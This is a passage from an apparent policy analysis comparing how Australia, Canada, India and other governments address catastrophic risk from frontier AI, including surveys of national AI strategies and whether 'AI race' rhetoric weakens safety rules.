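A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties, but that the government has set no date for introducing the legislation. If Parliament passes such a law, Australia will go from having no duties for frontier AI firms to having some of the strictest in the world.

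The proposal targets catastrophic risk better than the ten guardrails did. It would apply to a few companies, and its controls on development could cover the period before release, which British MPs found was unregulated in the UK. Requiring outside evaluation would go further than the EU's AI Act.

Which companies are covered depends on the definition of a frontier company, currently a developer of "the most technologically advanced models". A regulator could adapt this wording as models improve, but a company just behind the leaders could argue that it was exempt. A compute threshold would be cruder but easier to apply.

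### Canada's lapsed act and new strategy

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm, and ministers later proposed extra duties for general-purpose models. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, ending the session and any unfinished government bills. The government has not reintroduced the act.

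Canada founded a safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The full text, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), is built around trust and cites polling in which half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

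Even so, the chapter on protecting Canadians deals mostly with deepfakes, bias, disinformation and privacy. Two of its actions bear on frontier models. Canada will spend C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". Canada will also work with frontier companies and foreign partners against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", but this is an intention rather than a defined task, because no office is responsible for it and the strategy does not specify what the companies should do.

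The government has budgeted the same amount for these promises, C$50 million, as for a programme for artists and other creators who use AI. It plans to spend C$700 million on computing for small and medium-sized businesses and C$500 million on a growth fund for technology companies.

CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026) called the strategy "light on timelines and details". According to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, the strategy added nothing on legislation to prevent AI harms.

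Some legislation followed, but it addressed other harms. Bill C-34, introduced six days after the strategy, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Advocates quoted in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) wanted more and thought the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details. A separate privacy bill would create a Digital Safety Commission that could issue binding orders and fines of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026).

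Evan Solomon, the AI minister, spoke of "billions of dollars in fines". At 3 percent of global revenue, only a company with revenue of more than C$33 billion could be fined C$1 billion, so he must have meant the largest technology companies. The commission would also oversee privacy and social media, and a developer could meet its requirements on both without testing whether a model could help build a weapon. Canada's new framework for data centres is voluntary.

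### Canada's bet on research and diplomacy

Solomon has been fairly open about the gap. When a reporter asked him about safeguards in November, he pointed to existing approval rules for products such as AI medical devices, then called it "a real concern" that a frontier system might go "rogue". He also cited the privacy legislation, the planned regulator, the institute's funding and work on cybersecurity. The rest of his answer was about research and international cooperation (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

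The C$150 million is for research by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop AI that is safe by design and can oversee other systems. This is three times the new money for the institute. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) describes it as a Canadian investment, while Jäger credits it to Canada and Germany together. The research could be enormously valuable if it succeeds, but the grant gives the government no information about the models that companies are releasing now.

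Carney has proposed a Technology Stability Board, modelled on the body through which governments coordinate financial regulation. Countries would use it to cooperate on testing, release and incident reports. He also signed the 21-country call for control of frontier AI. On 9 November 2026, Canada joined five other states, ten companies and several civil society groups in the Paris call for AI safety and security.

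The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration is more specific about catastrophic risk than anything in the safety chapter of Canada's own strategy, which came out five months earlier.

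The commitment is still an intention. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", but Canada has no frontier AI law that would let an authority require developers to meet such standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, so they would probably agree to a standard if Canada wrote one.

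The Canadian institute signed a memorandum of understanding with its Korean counterpart in July, announced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would most directly produce new knowledge about a model.

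### India's guidelines

India briefly tried a stricter approach than Australia or Canada. In March 2024 its IT ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, set out an action plan with short, medium and long-term steps and divide the work among three bodies. An AI Governance Group coordinates policy across ministries, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it, and the AI Safety Institute handles "technical validation & safety research". The guidelines describe these tasks only loosely. The Federal's *Indias AI governance guidelines* lists audits and self-certification among the proposed ways to hold companies accountable.

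An official summary from the Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), states that the guidelines prioritise "innovation over restraint". The guidelines mention catastrophic risk mainly in a classification of risks. According to the exam-coaching company Lukmaan IAS, in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the categories include malicious use, loss of control and national security. India goes further than the American action plan by naming loss of control, but the guidelines attach no action to it.

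The institutions seem to have developed slowly. The government announced the institute in January 2025 as a hub linking universities and other research bodies. In February 2026, the official summary still described the institute, the group and the committee as bodies the guidelines "recommend" establishing.

That summary came out on the eve of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. As host, India had a chance to lead on frontier safety, as Britain had in 2023 and South Korea in 2024, but there is little sign that it did. The Paris call lists earlier efforts it builds on, including the company commitments made in Seoul, but does not mention Delhi. This is weak evidence because the list is not meant to be complete, but India also did not sign the Paris call or the 21-country statement. The summit's theme of "impact" suited a government that cares more about spreading AI than about controlling the few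 companies at the frontier.

The table grades the main commitments of all three governments.

| Country | Commitment | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Institute to test AI and monitor its risks, with A$29.9 million | December 2025 | Task with money |
| Australia | Six legal duties for frontier developers and a new regulator | November 2026 | Intention |
| Canada | C$50 million more for the institute to track risks and evaluate models | June 2026 | Task with money |
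| Canada | Work with frontier companies on cyber and security threats | June 2026 | Intention |
| Canada | Common framework for evaluating frontier models | November 2026 | Intention |
| India | Governance group, expert committee and institute to coordinate, advise and test | November 2025 | Assigned task |
| India | Loss of control named as a category of risk | November 2025 | Statement of concern |

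### Why hold back?

The three governments have similar reasons to be cautious about binding rules. Apart from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses and governments, their countries have few AI companies near the frontier. Australian or Canadian rules would apply mainly to American companies, which might respond by withholding their models. British ministers fear the same response to rules in the UK.

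Because these governments depend on foreign models, they are more nervous about losing access to them. The Canadian strategy calls AI "a game of scale that is dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers", and warns that reliance on foreign models gives others leverage, especially in government and defence. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* describes Australia's approach to frontier AI in similar terms. India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on critical minerals and AI supply chains, and may not want to quarrel with the US government over rules for American developers.

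Another reasonable argument is that national rules could duplicate work done elsewhere. If the EU already makes a developer assess a model for systemic risk, a second assessment for Canada may cost money and find nothing new. A small country may do better to have its few experts work on a neglected problem, such as how models behave in its own languages.

### What middle powers can do

A middle power is a country with significant influence, but less than the United States or China. It can affect frontier developers in at least three ways: by controlling access to its market, by buying AI itself, and by testing models jointly with other states.

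Australia is about to try making duties on AI developers a condition of operating in the country. The government says these duties would build trust and attract investment, and it evidently does not expect them to drive developers away. In September the country's cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). If the companies agreed, Australia would have power over part of the development process as well as sales.

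One country's rule can also help others, which weakens the argument that a small state's rules change little. A developer that hires an outside evaluator to satisfy Australia will have a report that Canadian or Indian officials can ask to see. It could also less easily tell other regulators that such an evaluation is impractical. Each further country that accepts the same report adds little to the developer's costs.

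However, the country with the most leverage over developers, India, has shown the least interest in binding rules. With more than 1.4 billion people, it is the market they would find hardest to leave. Australia has the boldest plan, but its market of about 28 million people would be much easier to leave.

Procurement is politically easier than legislation, because a government can usually put safety conditions in its contracts without a new law. The Canadian government intends to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for AI, which would give it some bargaining power. But in the strategy's chapter on Canadian champions, the purpose of buying is to help domestic companies grow. The same contracts could require independent tests for dangerous capabilities. This requirement would probably have the most effect on Cohere, which specialises in sensitive government and business work, and the least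 on an American company for which Ottawa is a minor customer.

Joint testing is the easiest option to start and the most dependent on goodwill. Canada works with the Australian, British and Korean institutes, and its strategy proposes that allied democracies pool their research, computing and procurement. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 partly to set shared evaluation standards. Several small institutes could divide the work and examine a model more thoroughly than any of them could alone. The developer would receive a single request for access, which it could still refuse unless one of the partner countries had a law requiring it to comply.

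Australia may become that partner. Its bill will show how far the fear about access is justified, since OpenAI and Anthropic will have to either accept outside evaluation or leave a country that is asking them to invest. If they accept, Canada will find it hard to keep arguing that a middle power cannot set terms. A delay or withdrawal would strengthen the case for acting only as a group and make the Technology Stability Board look much more necessary.

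## What surveys of many national strategies find

The governments covered so far have probably written more about catastrophic risk than most. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries had published national AI strategies by 2025. A search found no study that codes these strategies for commitments on catastrophic risk. Researchers have instead sorted strategies by theme, counted words in them, or checked which institutions governments have set up. Their results suggest that such commitments are rare among other governments, but nobody seems to have measured how rare.

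### Clusters of countries

The largest of these surveys, *How countries write their AI futures* by Antoine and Chalmers, covers 56 countries. They took each country's most recent strategy from x.Machina, a platform they co-founded to map AI governance, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not depend on keywords, so two governments can get similar scores while using different vocabulary.

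The paper then groups countries with similar profiles into four clusters, none of which matches the familiar American, European or Chinese model. The first includes the United States, Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh. The second includes China, India, Japan, Greece and Estonia, and the third includes France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The fourth, which includes Finland, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates, is made up of countries whose strategies contain little on any of the eight themes.

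Safety is not one of the themes. A government that promised to test whether models could help build weapons might get a higher score for regulation or no credit at all, and the results would not show which. The scores also may not show a government's attitude to a theme. For example, the label of the American cluster includes "Climate", although Trump attacked climate rules on his first day back in office.

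Other researchers applied topic modelling to 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021. This method uses an algorithm to find topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and treats each document as a mixture of topics. The researchers settled on three topics, which they named development, control and promotion. They also read the strategies, listed 13 functions that governments gave themselves, such as training workers and supporting companies, and sorted these under the same three headings. For each country, they then averaged each heading's share of the functions with its share of the text. For Lithuania, promotion made up 40 percent of the functions and 35 percent of the text, an average of 37.5 percent. Control averaged 34.5 percent, so Lithuania counts as a promoter by only three percentage points.

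The researchers found 11 of the 13 functions in the British strategy of 2021, more than in any other country's. But none of the functions is about catastrophic risk, so the results do not reflect the British government's sentence on non-aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The closest function, national security, appeared in only eight strategies, where governments wrote about defence investment, policing and cyber resilience.

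The table compares the two classifications with the legal position described in earlier sections.

| Country | Main theme, 2017–2021 strategies | Cluster in Antoine and Chalmers | Safety duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Promotion | Growth | No federal duties |
| United Kingdom | Promotion | Growth | No |
| Denmark | Control | Growth | Yes, under EU law |
| Germany | Control | Ethics and regulation | Yes, under EU law |
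| South Korea | Development | Ethics and regulation | Yes |
| China | Development | Economy and public services | Mainly on content |
| Japan | Development | Economy and public services | No |
| India | Promotion | Economy and public services | No |

Antoine and Chalmers think their method is a better guide to a country's regulatory direction than the three-model account. For frontier AI, the three-model account does better on at least one point, because all EU members share a binding law whatever their own strategies emphasise. Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that a country's place depends on the document chosen. The American legislative framework of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on their map.

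Topic models also have a more basic weakness for this question, because they pick out what many documents have in common. George Mason University researchers ran one on plans by government departments and other organisations in 38 countries. It produced five topics, of which data and governance appeared in 30 countries. A single paragraph about loss of control would probably not form its own topic, even if it contained the document's most important promise.

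### Aims without the means

Azin and Zandhessami examined whether governments backed their aims with instruments such as funding, new institutions or regulation. The distinction between aims and instruments is close to that between a statement of concern and an assigned task. Two coders looked for 12 kinds of aim and 10 kinds of instrument in each strategy, and scored the links between them from 0 to 3. A link scored 1 if the aim and instrument merely appeared in the same document, and 3 only if the government explained how the instrument would serve the aim.

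Ninety-five percent of the strategies included economic competitiveness as an aim, and 85 percent included ethical or responsible AI. Governments usually tied the economic aim to research funding, but they often backed their ethical aims with only a vague policy instrument or none at all. This was the most common mismatch between aims and instruments in the study. Since governments often fail to back up even a widely shared aim, they are unlikely to do better on catastrophic risk, which few of them mention.

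This is weak evidence, however. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15–20" strategies and list 20, all from 2017 to 2021, yet they report a trend that runs to 2025. They also count ethics and regulation among the best-matched pairs, with a strong link in 68 percent of strategies, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about mismatches. They give Finland the highest overall score for alignment, while Antoine and Chalmers put it in the cluster with little coverage of any theme. The researchers may have read different Finnish documents, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on either result as an assessment of Finland's policy.

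*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) uses a method that would suit the study of catastrophic risk better. It codes goals, approaches and principles at two levels of detail and records the passage supporting each code. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, received a code for increasing the number of skilled AI workers because it mentioned new university courses and training grants. Researchers could use the same method with codes for testing frontier models, overseeing compute and acting on a dangerous model. Others could then check the recorded passages and grade how firm each commitment was.

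### What the word "safety" counts

Counting words is quicker but much less reliable. Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, searched official documents from 11 countries and the EU for ten keywords. "Risk" made up 0.885 percent of the words in the Australian documents, about nineteen times its 0.046 percent share in the Chinese ones. Yet China already required a security assessment before companies released certain models, while Australia relied on voluntary guidance.

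The Chinese figure is also sensitive to small changes in wording. All of China's scores are multiples of about 0.046 percent, which suggests a text of roughly 2,200 words in which "risk" appears once, so a second mention would have doubled the score.

The EU AI Act has the same score for "risk" as Australia. Many of the Act's mentions of the word must come from its rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, so the count is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe.

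The word "safety" is even more ambiguous. Koundouri and colleagues compared what governments meant by safety controls and found that China meant censorship and monitoring of a model's output, while South Africa meant ethical frameworks and human involvement in decisions. Only Britain's controls, which included safety training for models and real-time monitoring, were close to what a frontier developer would mean by the term. In a passage on medical devices or cars, "safety" usually means that a product works without injuring anyone. Translation adds to the ambiguity because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

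The most striking finding is that none of the official documents surveyed addressed AGI. Britain's 2021 strategy did mention it, so the result depends on which documents are taken to represent each country. The finding has also become dated since May 2025, because China's five-year plan and South Korea's action plan both mention AGI. But South Korea's plan mentions it as something to build, in a passage with no safety measures. Whether a strategy mentions AGI therefore proves little about whether it addresses catastrophic risk.

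Researchers' own labels can mislead as well. The Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national* sorted the contents of five strategies from 2018 to 2020 into six themes, one of which was "AI getting out of control". This sounds like loss of control, but the passages are about other things:

- Egypt's government worried about bias, gender inequality and the loss of nuance in language and culture.
- Jordan's was concerned with privacy and breaches of data storage.
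- The United Arab Emirates expected a growing threat of cyberwarfare as industries came to depend on software.
- Qatar's strategy covered opaque algorithms and biased data.
- Saudi Arabia's made a general case for regulating data and AI so that people used them ethically.

Cyberwarfare could become catastrophic, but the strategies contained nothing about an AI system that resists its operators. The other themes were mostly hopes for growth, jobs and regional leadership, along with a fear of unemployment. The UAE linked its strategy to the goal of being the best country in the world by 2071.

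The five Arab strategies, the 31 in the topic-modelling study and the 20 that Azin and Zandhessami list all predate ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit. Very few officials anywhere were writing about catastrophic risk in 2019, so it would be unfair to treat its absence from a strategy of that year as a decision to ignore it. A fair survey would cover only strategies written or revised since 2023 and record the date of each one.

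### African strategies since ChatGPT

The best evidence on recent strategies outside the main AI powers comes from Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They read each document in full because they judged the collection too small and varied for topic modelling. They graded the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how detailed the implementation plans were.

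All 13 countries got the top grade for emphasis on development. Nigeria's government connects AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to be a hub for the continent. On safety, the grades were spread out:

| Attention to safety | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

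A government can get a high grade without having planned for a catastrophe. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weaker human oversight and systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. They found that governments wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's covers job losses and the power of technology platforms, but the strategies as a whole contained little sustained discussion of structural risks.

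A government's strategy can also treat safety quite differently from its leaders' speeches. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-high grade for safety, while its leaders' public statements received a low one. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to include goals that a government cannot carry out, so speeches may be a better guide to its priorities.

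The study's two categories only partly cover catastrophic risk. Loss of control is a structural risk, but using AI to make a biological weapon doesn't clearly fit either category. The study therefore shows that African governments have written little about uncontrolled AI, but is less informative about mass-casualty misuse. Most African states have no national AI strategy, so the study also covers the continent's most active governments.

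### What governments have set up

The World Internet Conference assessed countries' institutions and rules instead of the wording of their strategies. Its November 2026 report covers 24 countries. Thirteen are high-income, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, while Egypt, Ethiopia and India make up the lowest income group. Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to put each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The data run to 31 August 2026.

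In this system, a country that has a national strategy and a set of ethical principles but no AI legislation or binding rules is rated only in the second-lowest tier for laws and policies.

The report links five of the indicators to catastrophic and existential risks. The table shows how many countries reached one of the top two tiers, which the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements".

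| Capability | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and continuing compliance checks | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Less than 30% |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | About 20% |

About two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for coordinating their agencies. Governments have evidently found it easier to create committees and standards than to test models or control their release. Only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, although officials could set up a reporting channel without testing any models.

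Even these low figures may be too high. The deployment questions are about whether a country requires approval, licensing or filing, so a filing rule could count even if officials checked mainly for forbidden content. France, Germany and Italy, three of the 24 countries, all get credit for the same EU rules. The researchers also chose countries partly because public information about them was available, which probably favours those with more developed policies.

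The results may also err by understating what governments do, because the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence. A secret government testing programme, for example, would not count. The writers came mainly from Chinese institutions and assessed China along with its rivals, but they published no overall scores or ranking that could favour one country.

### Is silence a failing?

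A country with no frontier developer has a reasonable case for leaving catastrophic risk out of its AI strategy. Its officials have no laboratory to inspect and, if its market is small, little leverage over foreign developers. They also have more urgent work. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not be discussing AI while people lack electricity. If a health ministry is short of doctors, paying a team to evaluate frontier models would be hard to justify, especially when Britain and the United States already have such teams.

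Iluobe and Selvan accept that limited resources partly explain the silence but do not think they justify it. They argue that early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, so a government that waits will have fewer options later. Countries that stay out of the discussion may also have to accept rules and tests designed for other places. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues finding that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. Only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes.

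Another argument against silence is that a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that developed the model. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could reach countries that have never trained a model, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. Even countries without frontier developers therefore have a strong interest in how other governments treat theirs.

It makes sense for most governments to leave pre-release testing to others or to share its cost through a regional body. But even a country without a frontier developer can include AI in its emergency plans, require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and name an office to receive warnings from abroad. A country that hosts large data centres for foreign companies can also ask who is using them and for what. Omitting these measures is harder to excuse than omitting testing, because they are fairly cheap and no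 foreign government can carry them out on the country's behalf.

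## Does race language go with weaker safety provisions?

The nine governments compared here show no simple relationship between race language and weaker safety provisions. The American action plan of 2025 opens by announcing a race and places no safety duty on developers, and the two may be connected. However, a government that fears a rival has reasons both to build some safeguards and to drop others.

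### How a race could weaken safeguards

Testing a model before release takes time, and a government that believes it must reach some level of AI before a rival does will count that time as a loss. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict. They thought the rhetoric of a race could also do harm, even if no rival was racing.

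American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, argues that national power depends on winning the AI race and lists overregulation among the chief obstacles America faces. Companies have used the same argument against particular safety rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI's submission on the American action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal.

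Participants in US Senate hearings also cast alternative approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to "anti-American". Leach (2026) found this in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which analysed six hearings from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 people who testified came from the technology industry.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice": a state gives up safety oversight in order to win. He leaves aside whether the race is real and asks if the sacrifice would make a country safer. For that, three assumptions have to hold:

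- The lead that a country gains by moving faster must last.
- Safety rules must slow developers down a good deal.
- The extra speed must do more for national security than the oversight would have done.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But an official who believes in the race could conclude that, with so thin a lead, even a short delay matters. On the second, he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is imperfect because a factory can often keep producing while it installs a filter, but a developer waiting for a required test result cannot release the model.

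Abiri's third objection is the strongest. He argues that abandoning safeguards such as screening DNA orders would put biological weapons within reach of many more people, including a country's enemies. The American plan, however, called for stricter screening than Biden had required.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a less visible effect, in which rules remain in place but set a lower standard. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have cited an arms race with China to justify looser risk thresholds (the levels of danger above which somebody has to act), so that the armed forces can adopt AI faster.

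The history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount complicates their argument. American engineers devised the first formal risk analyses for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks of routine living. The Cold War was a much clearer race than the present one, yet the United States still set explicit limits on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West think the difference is that elected representatives and regulators largely set the older thresholds, whereas AI companies are now setting their own.

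### Whether China is running the same race

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". On this view, the idea of a race is largely Western, and China's leaders mostly want AI for other purposes. The evidence is set out in a Transformer article, based on a paper that the article's writer and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with others. China's "AI Plus" policy does not mention artificial general intelligence. The country's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the state has not tried to pool the nation's computing power for a single large project. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

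If this is right, an American safeguard would put the US at much less of a disadvantage than its opponents suppose, because China is not about to overtake it. But the evidence is better on the Chinese state than on Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). And in 2017 China did set out to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, the plan that first alarmed Washington.

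### Why a race might strengthen safeguards

Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that falling behind is the greater danger. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over most AI research, which would speed up the leader's progress and widen the gap. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match. Finally, it could disarm its opponents, or force them to stop their AI programmes, with little loss to itself. Some who hold this view hope that a group of democracies would use such a lead to negotiate limits on the technology. On this view, a lead of a few months could be decisive, so a three-month safety test is a serious delay.

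The doctrine depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues say this is where it differs from what they call the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect equally fast progress but think humans would lose control. If those supporters are right, winning the race would not protect the winner.

A small calculation shows which safeguards a race should threaten. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *p* and lowers the probability of winning the race by *q*. If *C* is the harm from the catastrophe and *R* is the harm from losing, the safeguard is worth having when

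*p* × *C* > *q* × *R*

Race language makes losing seem worse. If officials think losing would be as bad as a catastrophe, they should reject a test that makes catastrophe one percentage point less likely but victory two points less likely. But fear of losing is irrelevant to a safeguard that causes no delay, because the safeguard doesn't reduce the chance of winning. Security that stops a rival from stealing a model increases that chance, so fear of losing is a reason to adopt it.

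Race language should therefore change which safeguards a strategy includes more than how many. The American plan fits this pattern fairly well. It calls for testing adversaries' models, enforcing chip controls, securing military data centres and making AI reliable enough for the armed forces, but it does not require models to be tested before release.

A concern with speed alone doesn't explain well why Trump revoked the reporting duty, though, because telling the government about a large training run would have delayed it by no more than some paperwork. A general dislike of regulation explains the decision better. Trump's adviser David Sacks did link the revocation to the race, saying after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so Sacks was probably justifying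 a decision Trump had already made.

### Nine governments compared

The table compares the race language in each government's main plan with that government's strongest commitments, including laws and orders outside the plan, as of early December 2026. Race language is strong if the plan presents AI as a contest the country must win. It is moderate if the government aims to lead, reach a certain rank or avoid falling behind, and weak if the plan is mainly about competitiveness, growth or independence.

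| Government | Race language | Highest grade on evaluation | Highest grade on compute oversight | Loss of control named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Task with a date | None | Not in the plan; a report on "model control" is under way |
| China | Moderate | Legal duty, mainly on content | None | Yes, in the safety framework |
| European Union | Moderate | Legal duty | Legal duty, covering models | Yes, in the Code of Practice |
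| South Korea | Moderate | Legal duty | Legal duty, covering models | Yes, in the safety institute's remit |
| United Kingdom | Moderate | Task with money | None | Yes |
| Japan | Moderate | Assigned task | None | No |
| Australia | Weak | Task with money | None | Not in its main commitments |
| Canada | Weak | Task with money | None | Yes, in the Paris declaration |
| India | Weak | Assigned task | None | Yes, as a category of risk |

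The answer depends on whether safety provisions are measured by governments' instructions to their own officials or by duties on developers. The United States has the strongest race language, but it also explicitly calls for evaluating frontier models, which CAISI is doing. Its instructions to officials put it about level with Britain and ahead of Japan and India. It places no safety duties on developers, but neither do five of the other eight governments.

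The loss-of-control column supports the hypothesis best, because the American plan omits the subject and most of the others mention it somewhere. But mentioning it takes little effort, and India does so without attaching any action to it.

Measured by legal duties on evaluation, race language goes with stronger safety provisions, contrary to the hypothesis. Three of the six governments with strong or moderate race language have such a duty in force, while none of the three with weak race language does.

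### How little it takes to change the pattern

That result is fragile too. If only tests for dangerous capabilities count, China no longer qualifies and the first group's share falls from three in six to two in six. If Australia's Parliament then passes the six duties the government announced in November, the second group will have one in three, the same share, and the pattern will disappear.

Of the nine governments, only the EU and South Korea have legal duties on evaluation that are aimed at catastrophic risk. Comparing the United States with the other eight does not help, because the share of a one-member group with such duties can only be 0 or 100 percent. If the two governments with duties had been chosen at random, the United States would have been left out 78 percent of the time, so its lack of a duty is very weak evidence that race language was the cause.

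A second problem is that hosting frontier developers could produce both the race language and the safety provisions that accompany it. A country with leading companies has a lead to lose, and those companies appeal to national rivalry when they lobby. It can also more easily arrange to test unreleased models, because the developers are close by and want good relations with their own government. The American combination of race talk, voluntary testing and no duties on developers is roughly what one would expect from such a country, whether or not the talk has any effect. A country that hosts leading developers without such talk would make a useful comparison. China comes closest, but it tests models mainly for content, which the Party's wish to control information explains better than its relations with Washington do.

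The nine rows are also not independent, and when governments copy one another, a match between two rows adds little evidence. South Korea took its compute threshold from an American document, Japan used Britain's institute as the benchmark for its own, and several institutes came out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

Race language in one country can also affect safety provisions in another. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to adopt a similar deregulatory stance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If the participant was right, American language weakened a Chinese provision, and a table that matches each government's language with its own rules would not show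 that effect.

### The American order of 2026

Changes within one country are better evidence, because the developers, the legal system and often the officials stay the same. The clearest case is the June 2026 order on frontier models, which has versions from before and after an argument about China.

On 21 May, about three hours before Trump was due to sign the order, the White House called off the ceremony. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House official, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

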